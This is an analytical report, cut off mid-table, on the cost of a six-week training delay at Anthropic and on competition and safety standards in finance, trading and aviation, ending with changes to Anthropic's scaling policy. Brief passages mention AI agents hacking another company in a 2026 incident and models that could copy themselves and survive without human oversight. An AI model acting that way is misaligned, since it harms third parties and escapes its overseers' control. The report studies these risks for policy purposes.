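The last figure is the right measure of the total burden, but the amount due soon matters more to a company considering a six-week delay. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Unless sales grow, these contracts alone will cost more in that year than all its customers pay.

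Anthropic has plenty of money for now. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, and its stock market listing then raised another $81 billion. The danger is a longer period of weak growth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights a warning that slower-than-expected growth could strain Anthropic's finances and raise the risk of default, because revenue depends on usage while many infrastructure costs are fixed.

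One contract penalises slow growth directly. Anthropic may borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom, a chip supplier, to help cover its lease payments. The loans would be convertible notes, which the lender can swap for shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. UA.News doesn't give the conditions, so it isn't clear how close a six-week delay would bring Anthropic to missing them.

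Some of the spending is more flexible. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. According to the September draft, Anthropic could cancel most of its agreements with SpaceX's AI business at 90 days' notice. Cancelling would not save money during a six-week delay, but it could save a lot in a year-long slowdown. Anthropic has to plan further ahead for other capacity, because it buys that capacity 12 to 18 months before it expects the revenue. A developer that wants to go slowly in 2028 would ideally start signing smaller contracts now.

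### Six weeks in dollars

Suppose that a six-week delay moves Anthropic's whole growth curve back by six weeks. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, up 47% on the quarter before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so at that rate revenue grows by a factor of 1.47^(6/13), or about 1.19, in six weeks. A company running six weeks late therefore earns 1/1.19 of what it would have earned, which is about 16% less. That comes to $2.8 billion a quarter for as long as the lag lasts. (An earlier report of $16.8 billion and 45% growth gives $2.6 billion.)

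This is an upper bound on what the lag itself costs, because it counts all of Anthropic's growth as coming from new models. Some of the growth came from new customers for existing models, and some from new chips that let Anthropic meet demand it had been turning away, and both can continue without a new model. But the calculation leaves out customers who move to a rival during the delay and never come back, and there is no good public data on how many would.

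The cost of a delay depends heavily on how fast the company is growing. At Anthropic's second-quarter growth rate, a six-week delay would have cost it about a third of its revenue. At 10% growth a quarter, the same delay would cost about 4%. A developer therefore has the most to lose from waiting when its technology is taking off, which may also be when waiting matters most for safety.

A delay reduces profit by less than it reduces revenue. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, losing $2.8 billion in revenue would leave about $1.8 billion less to spend on everything else. That would have roughly quadrupled Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, but it is only a little over 1% of the $146.6 billion the company had available. Anthropic could easily afford one such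 delay, though a series of them could cause problems under the loan terms described above.

### When models help to build their successors

A lab that delays also loses research time, which is worth more if its models speed up its research. After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Thezvi says that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop" (recursive self-improvement) and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from bringing in embedded evaluators.

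Five weeks later, Anthropic did postpone a training run on its own. Thezvi had also written that the filing understated the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and the postponement somewhat supports him. But the delay was only six weeks, so Anthropic may not see it as a departure from the filing.

The prospectus also warns that this plan, in which models contribute to Anthropic's own research, could lead AI to progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic is therefore telling investors that its business depends on a plan that its safety work may not keep up with.

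METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, which gives an idea of how much the loop is already worth. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the baseline pace. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

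Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to the use of AI, but considers this number very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic without AI help would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. A developer that stopped using its models for research would then fall to about 60% of its present speed. This helps explain why a limit on internal use is so much harder for a company to accept than a late release.

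It also means that if Anthropic stopped all its work on capabilities for six weeks, it would lose what used to be 12 weeks of progress, or between 8 and 18 weeks across METR's range. Postponing pretraining alone would lose far less, but the comparison shows why a delay of the same length may set a lab back further each year.

There are good reasons to be careful with METR's estimate:

- The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.
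- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.
- Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

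NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR doesn't take payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to their models and its own team partly disagreed about the findings. The redactions are a bigger problem, because they leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions keep the public from seeing the best evidence on what a lab would lose by slowing down.

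The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that three of the models behind the speed-up finished training between July and October, and that Anthropic was still using them only internally when METR reported.

### How investors and customers reacted

Before the listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that Anthropic's valuation would show whether investors see safety as a strength or a hindrance. The first apparent test came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced its training delay. Its shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45, raising its market value by about $190 billion to nearly $1.42 trillion.

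This does not show that investors rewarded caution. Anthropic also joined several of MSCI's global share indexes at the close of trading on the same day, and funds that copy those indexes have to buy the shares regardless of the company's plans. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions rumours of strong November sales and of a coming announcement about encryption. A second German article, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), suggests that investors may expect a careful company to do better under regulation, but adds that nobody outside can tell what moved the price.

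The share price was also volatile already. On 24 November it had fallen below its issue price of $83 during a broad sell-off in technology shares (Zoller, 2026, *NASDAQ-Titel Anthropic-Aktie und S&P 500*). Even without the index purchases, the direct cost of the delay would be nearly impossible to detect in the share price, because a loss of $2.8 billion is about 0.2% of the company's value that morning and the price can move by several percent in a few hours. At most, the episode suggests that shareholders didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

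Customers' spending is probably a better guide. In early December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its own target for the quarter. The newspaper attributed the shortfall to the muted reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The shortfall is about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion a quarter, roughly the same as the upper bound for Anthropic's six-week lag.

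The comparison is loose, because a target can be too optimistic and the newspaper's explanation may be incomplete. Still, it suggests that releasing a disappointing model on time can cost a developer about as much as releasing a good one six weeks late. If so, a developer that uses a delay to make its model more dependable could recover part of what the delay costs.

### Who can overrule the investors

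Anthropic's shareholders would have trouble forcing it to go faster, because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes this structure as more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and says it could lead some investors to value the shares less highly. The duty gives directors a good answer to shareholders who complain about a delay, but it doesn't require them to delay, since they could equally argue that humanity benefits if Anthropic stays ahead of less careful rivals.

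The votes matter more than the duty. Anthropic has several kinds of share:

- Class A shares are the ones that the public buys. They carry ordinary votes and a claim on the company's profits.
- Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no votes unless they sell them.
- The founders share a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and it keeps that percentage however many new shares the company issues.
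- Class T shares belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and let it elect a majority of the board. They carry no claim on profits.
- Employees get Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and vote them on certain special matters.

Amodei and his six co-founders can outvote every other Anthropic shareholder on ordinary questions. The trust is supposed to be a check on everyone, including them. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a plan to give control of the board to experts who would gain only a limited amount from the company's success. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. He also doubts that the trust would act as a safety body, and thinks its role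 is good corporate governance in general.

These arrangements protect the founders if they decide to slow down, but public shareholders can't stop them from racing, and it is doubtful that the trust could. The structure moves the choice from the market to seven people, who are among those with the most to gain from the company's success.

Anthropic's share structure doesn't protect it from its creditors. Broadcom's interest rate goes up if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, whatever the founders, the trust or the shareholders think. Anthropic must also pay Amazon and Google the difference if it spends less with them than it promised. A company with these share classes probably faces more pressure from the contracts it has signed than from its shareholders.

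### Pressure to be careful

The forces that favour caution are harder to measure in dollars. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety work are unclear, and Wang and Soni found no figure in the filing for how much it spends on that work. Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. If that week was typical, and if the roughly $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use is the right base, safety work used about $350 million of computing in the first half of 2026. That is about an eighth of the most that a six-week lag could cost in a single quarter.

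Liability is the only force that allows even a hypothetical calculation. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that people harmed by its models could sue, and that it may not be able to insure itself adequately. Suppose an accident led to claims large enough to bankrupt the company. Shareholders would lose their entire stake, worth about $1.42 trillion at the price on 30 November. A delay that costs $2.8 billion would then be worth its cost to shareholders if it made such an accident less likely by 0.2 percentage points.

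That isn't a large reduction, so liability could in principle justify quite a lot of caution. But this assumes that courts would hold the developer responsible and that the six weeks would make models that much safer. Lifland's estimate that delaying pretraining gains only a few days gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. Nobody knows the probabilities well enough to say whether a particular delay would reduce the risk by more or less than 0.2 points.

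A company's incentive to prevent accidents is also limited by how much it can pay. A 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage has an expected harm of $50 billion, but the expected loss to Anthropic's shareholders is at most $14 billion, or 1% of the company's value, so spending more than that on prevention isn't worth it to them. Because this limit rises with the share price, a developer worth over a trillion dollars has more reason to be careful than a start-up with little to lose. Liability doesn't help with the very worst outcomes, since, as Thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would be equally worthless if it killed everyone.

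A damaged reputation can reduce sales even without a lawsuit. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, even if Anthropic's models weren't involved. This gives each lab a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because the lab that causes an incident shares the damage with all the others. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter despite the year's incidents with AI agents, although it might have grown faster without them.

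Customers could push more strongly towards caution if they choose models for their reliability. Amodei argued in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This is sensible, since a company that lets an AI agent into its computer systems has good reason to worry about what the agent will do there. Anthropic's growth among business customers fits this argument, but it fits equally well with businesses buying Claude because it writes good software. The complaints about the Opus models in the third quarter also seem to have been about how well they worked.

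Amodei's "race to the top" relies on recruitment. That pressure could well be real, because a frontier lab depends on a small number of researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire, but nobody has measured it, and thezvi's objection still applies. Which safety practices rivals copy probably depends on how much they cost. Adopting another lab's method of testing models takes some staff time and computing power, while a rival that copied Anthropic's six-week delay could, if it were the same size and growing as fast, lose up to $2.8 billion in sales each quarter until it caught up.

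## What competition did to standards in finance and other industries

Frontier AI developers have competed for only a few years, too short a time to show how competition affects their standards. Banks, rating agencies and aircraft makers have competed for decades, and economists have studied some of them using records of millions of decisions.

### Mortgage lenders before 2008

A mortgage lender sets its standards by choosing which applicants to turn down and how much to lend the rest relative to their income. American lenders expanded subprime lending, or mortgages for people with weak credit histories, from 9% of new mortgages in 2000 to 20% in 2006. Many of these borrowers then fell behind on their payments, which helped set off the financial crisis.

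*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) uses more than 50 million mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006 to find where lenders had become less strict. It compares each metropolitan area across years and controls for house prices, incomes, unemployment and nationwide changes.

Subprime lenders turned down about half of their applications on average. When the number of competing lenders in an area rose by one standard deviation (about 65% more lenders), their denial rate fell by 3 percentage points. The denial rate of prime lenders, who serve people with good credit histories, did not change significantly.

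The researchers then looked only at lenders already established in an area. For every 10 percentage points of the subprime market that newcomers took, the established lenders' denial rate fell by about 1.5 points, a modest drop relative to the average of 51%. In the prime market, the drop was about 0.2 points and barely statistically significant.

In a boom, competition can weaken lending standards. Many applicants are new borrowers whom no lender has refused, so the average applicant is a better risk and careful checks are less worthwhile. A lender that insists on them can lose business to one that doesn't. New lenders also had slightly cheaper funding, at 2.7% against 2.9% for established lenders, so they could compete on price as well. Without so many new borrowers, more competition could in theory have made lenders stricter, because rejected applicants would have had more lenders to try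 and each lender would have seen more people whom its rivals had already refused.

Lenders were also selling more of their mortgages to investors, which gave them less reason to care whether borrowers would repay. Subprime lenders turned down fewer applicants in areas where lenders sold more of their loans. But when Dell'Ariccia and colleagues accounted for these sales, the estimated effect of the number of lenders shrank by only about a sixth, so the sales don't explain most of it. Another test, which used migration into an area to predict demand for subprime loans, gives more reason to doubt the effect, which changed sign and was not statistically significant. They don't report the same tests for the effect of new lenders.

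The summary of the published version, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), puts more emphasis on demand and doesn't mention new lenders. Where demand grew faster, lenders denied fewer applications and gave less weight to the size of the loan relative to income. Competition probably loosened subprime standards, but rising demand, rising house prices and loan sales together seem to have loosened them more.

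### A third rating agency

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The main grades run from AAA, the safest, down through "investment grade" to "speculative grade", or junk. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors, who want an accurate rating, get it free.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until Fitch became a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses that difference to compare the two older agencies' ratings under strong and weak competition.

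As Fitch's share rose, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. They also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies that Standard & Poor's rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch had a small share. That ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch had a large share, so the ratings were much less informative.

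One possible reason is that a good reputation is worth less to a company that expects less future business. Suppose a rating agency can gain *g* now by inflating a client's rating, but has a probability *q* of being found out and losing future profits worth *V*. Honesty is more profitable as long as *qV* is greater than *g*. With invented numbers, if *V* is $300 million, *q* is 10% and *g* is $25 million, the expected loss from inflating the rating is $30 million, so the agency stays honest. If a new competitor cuts *V* to $200 million, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the agency inflates the rating. Defaults are rare and often come years after the rating, so *q* is small even before competition increases.

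Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations:

- Fitch might have grown fastest where business was booming, but its share was unrelated to growth in debt or to several measures of profitability.
- It might have chosen the safest companies. In fact, the individual bonds it rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies.
- Defaults might have been harder to predict in the industries where it grew. Yet companies' accounts predicted default just as well there as elsewhere.

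These checks are fairly convincing, but they didn't settle the matter. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries.

Evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient, so an established company may respond to a lenient newcomer by becoming stricter, perhaps to protect its reputation. The paper also finds that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

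### Charles Prince and the music

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He resigned that November, on the day Citigroup announced writedowns of $8 billion to $11 billion, according to Mother Jones' *Citi's Fallen Gurus Repent*.

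Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in April 2010 that his remark was about leveraged lending, which is lending to companies that already carry a lot of debt, though people often quote it as a confession about mortgages. *Citigroup chiefs sorry for losses on mortgage securities* (The Irish Times, 2010) reports that he also said he had asked regulators to curb risky lending. He thought Citigroup couldn't have stopped by itself because it couldn't tell its bankers to stay out of the market "and expect to have any people left."

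Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince Confirms That Risky Behavior Drives Out Prudent* (2010) quotes that testimony and asks for evidence that he ever approached the regulators. Henry Paulson, who was Treasury secretary in 2007, provides some in his memoir *On the Brink*. He describes a dinner at the New York Federal Reserve in June of that year where Prince asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks. The dinner was a few weeks before the famous remark and well before the writedowns. Paulson was writing from memory more than two years later, but he had no obvious reason to invent a story that makes Prince look better.

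If the account is right, Prince was in the prisoner's dilemma described at the start and was asking for a common rule. The account also shows how a company's own staff can keep it in a race. Prince feared losing his bankers as much as losing his customers, and an AI developer could similarly fear losing its researchers.

But competition explains only part of what went wrong at Citigroup. Much of the damage came from mortgage securities rather than leveraged loans. Prince and Robert Rubin, a senior board member, said they hadn't known until autumn 2007 how risky the mortgage assets were, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*. If so, they weren't reluctantly accepting a known risk to keep up with competitors.

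Prince had even tried to strengthen the bank's controls. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he recalled that when he became chief executive in 2003, he made the chief risk officer report directly to him. The officer's pay no longer depended on the profits of the businesses he was checking. AI developers could sensibly copy this arrangement for their safety staff, but it didn't save Citigroup.

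A stronger regulator might not have saved Citigroup. American Banker's *No One Was Sleeping as Citi Slipped* reports that Charles Prince, the bank's former chief executive, said regulators had watched the bank day by day and misjudged its mortgage securities just as the bank had. A 2009 Federal Reserve review, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted at its hearings, called the supervision of Citigroup "less-than-effective". A common rule can stop companies from doing what they all know to be dangerous, but it doesn't help much if the regulator has misjudged the danger too.

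### A race worth five billion dollars a year

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. One of their methods is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public information by reacting to it slightly sooner than others. Suppose a trader in London is offering a share at £10.00 when news from another market makes it worth £10.01. The trader rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price. If one of their orders reaches the exchange before the cancellation, that firm gains a penny at the trader's expense.

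Ordinary market data contain only the orders that succeeded, so researchers could not see who lost these races. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel.

They found about 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, or roughly one a minute. The winner was typically 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead of the first loser. A race was worth only about £2 on average, but these races made up about 22% of all trading in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms won 82% of them. The researchers estimate that the prizes in share trading add up to about $5 billion a year worldwide.

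Almost all of that money comes from other people. When a fast firm buys at an outdated price, the trader who posted the price loses what the firm gains. Traders protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse prices, so ordinary investors pay for it. The racing firms also spend heavily on microwave links, special hardware and skilled staff to gain a few millionths of a second, which benefits nobody else.

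Exchanges could remove the reward for being fastest by holding frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval and process them together instead of one at a time. Arriving a microsecond earlier would then make no difference, though firms could still compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating races to trade first would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

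The race for speed in electronic trading comes closest to Gan's model, in which most of the hurry comes from a contest over who gets a prize, but it doesn't prove that AI works the same way. Trading a millionth of a second faster is worthless to the public, whereas people may benefit a good deal from getting a better AI model months earlier. Competition in electronic trading also brought benefits at first, by making trading much cheaper in the 1990s and early 2000s. An AI developer's gain from being faster is probably part new value and part value taken from rivals, and nobody has measured the split.

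### Inspectors, scientists and Boeing

Some of the clearest evidence outside finance comes from garages that test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 American facilities. The driver pays for the test and usually wants to pass, but the pollution harms other people. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

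Customers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere when there were more garages to choose from. Garages in busy areas might also have higher pass rates because they get better-maintained cars, but that wouldn't explain why more of these customers left. Customers here could see exactly what they were buying, and they wanted lower standards. The state also limited what garages could charge, which left garages fewer honest ways to compete.

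Competition can affect the quality of work even without customers. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A public database records how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could compare quality objectively.

Hill and Stein first estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more teams, which finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. To test whether these proteins were just harder to work on, they looked at publicly funded consortia whose scientists had less need to publish first. The pattern was weaker among these scientists, which is good evidence that rushing caused part of the loss of quality.

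It also casts some doubt on the suggestion in Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* that scientific rivals may restrain themselves while commercial rivals rarely do. The biologists hurried even though they were competing for credit rather than sales.

The same article cites Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning for AI developers. In December 2010, Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and the following July American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft but chose to put larger engines on the existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper.

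The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software acted on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training was needed. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

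A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to make the 737 MAX compete with the new Airbus. That pressure gave Boeing a reason to hurry, but one disaster isn't enough to establish how much it contributed. Airbus faced the same competition and didn't have a comparable disaster with its new aircraft. Oversight was also weak enough for Boeing to hide what it had done. The American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software.

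### Competition that didn't make things worse

Economists used to think that competition made banks riskier because it reduced their future profits and so gave them less to lose. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicolò, 2005) pointed out that borrowers also choose how much risk to take, and that the interest rate affects their choice.

Take a company that borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one returns $130 with a probability of 95% and the risky one returns $132 with a probability of 85%. If either fails, the company has nothing and the bank isn't repaid. (The numbers are invented.)

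| Company owes | Company's expected gain, safe project | Company's expected gain, risky project | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $108 | 0.95 × $22 = $20.90 | 0.85 × $24 = $20.40 | 5% |
| $128 | 0.95 × $2 = $1.90 | 0.85 × $4 = $3.40 | 15% |

At the higher rate, the company prefers the risky project because repaying the debt would take nearly all of what the safe one would earn. A bank without competitors would still charge $128, because it expects to get back 0.85 × $128 = $108.80, and the most it could expect while keeping the company on the safe project is about 0.95 × $113 = $107.35. If competition forces the repayment down to $108, the company chooses the safe project and the loan's chance of failing drops from 15% to 5%.

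*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) adds an opposing effect. Lower loan rates also reduce the income banks earn from borrowers who repay, which banks use to absorb losses. In the paper's model, some competition can make banks safer, but a lot of it makes them riskier.

There is no obvious equivalent in AI, since a developer's prices don't clearly push its customers towards more dangerous uses. But the theory shows that competition doesn't always lower safety. The effect depends on who chooses the risk and how competition changes that person's incentives.

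Commercial aviation is the most encouraging case. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes, and competition increased sharply. Flying kept getting safer, although critics had feared that airlines would save money on maintenance. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell by a factor of about 39, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

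Flying became much safer while airlines competed strongly, but this doesn't show that competition made it safer, because better engines, navigation and warning systems account for much of the improvement. Financial pressure may still have affected safety at individual airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller airlines. A safety regime that works for financially healthy companies may therefore be under more strain when a company is short of money.

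### What separates the cases

Buyers' ability to judge quality protects the public only if buyers want the same thing as everyone else. Investors couldn't easily judge a mortgage or a bond rating, and standards fell. But drivers wanted lenient tests and got them. In aviation, buyers mostly want what the public wants, because they are on board. Passengers can't judge an aircraft's maintenance, but everybody hears about a crash.

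Who bears the loss seems to matter more. In most of the cases where standards fell, someone other than the company making the decision bore much of it. Mortgage lenders could pass bad loans to investors, garages left the public with the pollution, and fast traders took their profits from slower ones. By contrast, an airline that has a crash loses an aircraft, faces claims from families and may lose its passengers' trust.

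Aviation also has independent investigators, who examine crashes and publish the causes so that every airline and manufacturer can learn from them. Bank supervisors monitored Citigroup daily but made the same mistakes it did. Boeing's case shows that the timing of outside scrutiny matters a great deal. The checks before the first flight failed, and outsiders identified the faulty software only after the crashes, when regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States.

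The danger that one company's failure will hurt others protects against recklessness less than it seems to. In 2007, banks were so closely connected that the failure of one could ruin others, but this didn't make them careful. Each bank could hope that its rivals would hold back. Shared losses help if they lead companies to accept common inspections or rules, as airlines and manufacturers generally do.

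Here is how AI developers compare on each point.

| Test | AI developers in 2026 | Most similar case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers see quality? | They can judge how capable a model is much better than how safe it is | Credit ratings | Customers use models every day, so they notice ordinary faults much sooner than investors notice a bad rating |
| Who bears the loss? | The developer, up to what it can pay, and outsiders beyond that | Subprime mortgages | A lender could sell a bad loan, but a developer remains exposed to a dangerous model, especially one it uses itself |
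| Does an outside body investigate failures? | Outside assessors do, but they largely depend on access that developers grant | Boeing's safety checks before the crashes | Aviation regulators could ground the aircraft, while an outside assessor can't withdraw a model |
| Does one company's failure hurt all? | Probably, through public anger and new regulation | Banking before 2008 | Governments could rescue banks, but might be unable to undo the worst AI accidents |

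On these tests, AI looks more like lending or credit ratings than aviation, though there are too few cases to tell which test matters most. AI developers could move closer to aviation on the third row fairly quickly, because a law could give investigators access and the power to publish, and the technology wouldn't have to change first.

Aviation became safe partly by learning from hundreds of fatal accidents, each of which left the rest of the industry intact. Investigators can learn the same way from AI failures of that size, such as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. But they can't learn this way from an accident so large that nobody gets to try again. To prevent one, the checks before release, or before training, would have to work the first time.

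## What became of written safety commitments

AI developers have written down many of the checks they intend to make before they train or release a dangerous model. A company can go back on a safety commitment by breaking it or by rewriting it. To see how much a commitment ever required, it helps to divide it into five parts:

- The trigger is the event that brings the promise into force, such as a model passing a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.
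- The required action is what the company must then do.
- The exit clause is wording that lets the company off.
- The judge decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company has done enough.
- The penalty is what the company suffers if it doesn't keep the promise.

Anthropic's loan agreement with Broadcom raises the interest rate if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, and Broadcom has an obvious reason to check. Safety commitments tend to be weaker because the company usually judges its own compliance and faces no penalty for falling short.

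### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Models of the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

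Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model set off a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training it until they were, unless a closer look showed that the test had been too cautious. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

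The exit clause was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless someone stopped it. Even then, it would act only after consulting governments. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out loosening the rules just because rivals' models were equally dangerous, since that could lead to a "race to the bottom".

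Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That promise was gone by version 3.0, and the long computing contracts described earlier would now make a pause of a year or more much harder to pay for.

Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it did so several times. The public log of these changes (Anthropic, 2026) also records some small lapses from the first year. In one case, the company finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. That explanation may well be true, but the change also shows that a company that writes its own rules can extend a deadline after missing it.

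In October 2024, a footnote in version 2.0 gave Anthropic more room to lower its required safeguards. It could do so if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and make the case for regulation to the US government. The main promise remained until version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

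### What replaced it

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) split the company's earlier promise into what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals and what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following" them alone. The policy attributes this to a collective action problem. If careful developers pause while others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research.

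Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model nears the next safety level before the safeguards are ready | Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model; or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk |
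| Required action | Stop training or delay release until the safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until Anthropic matches those competitors |
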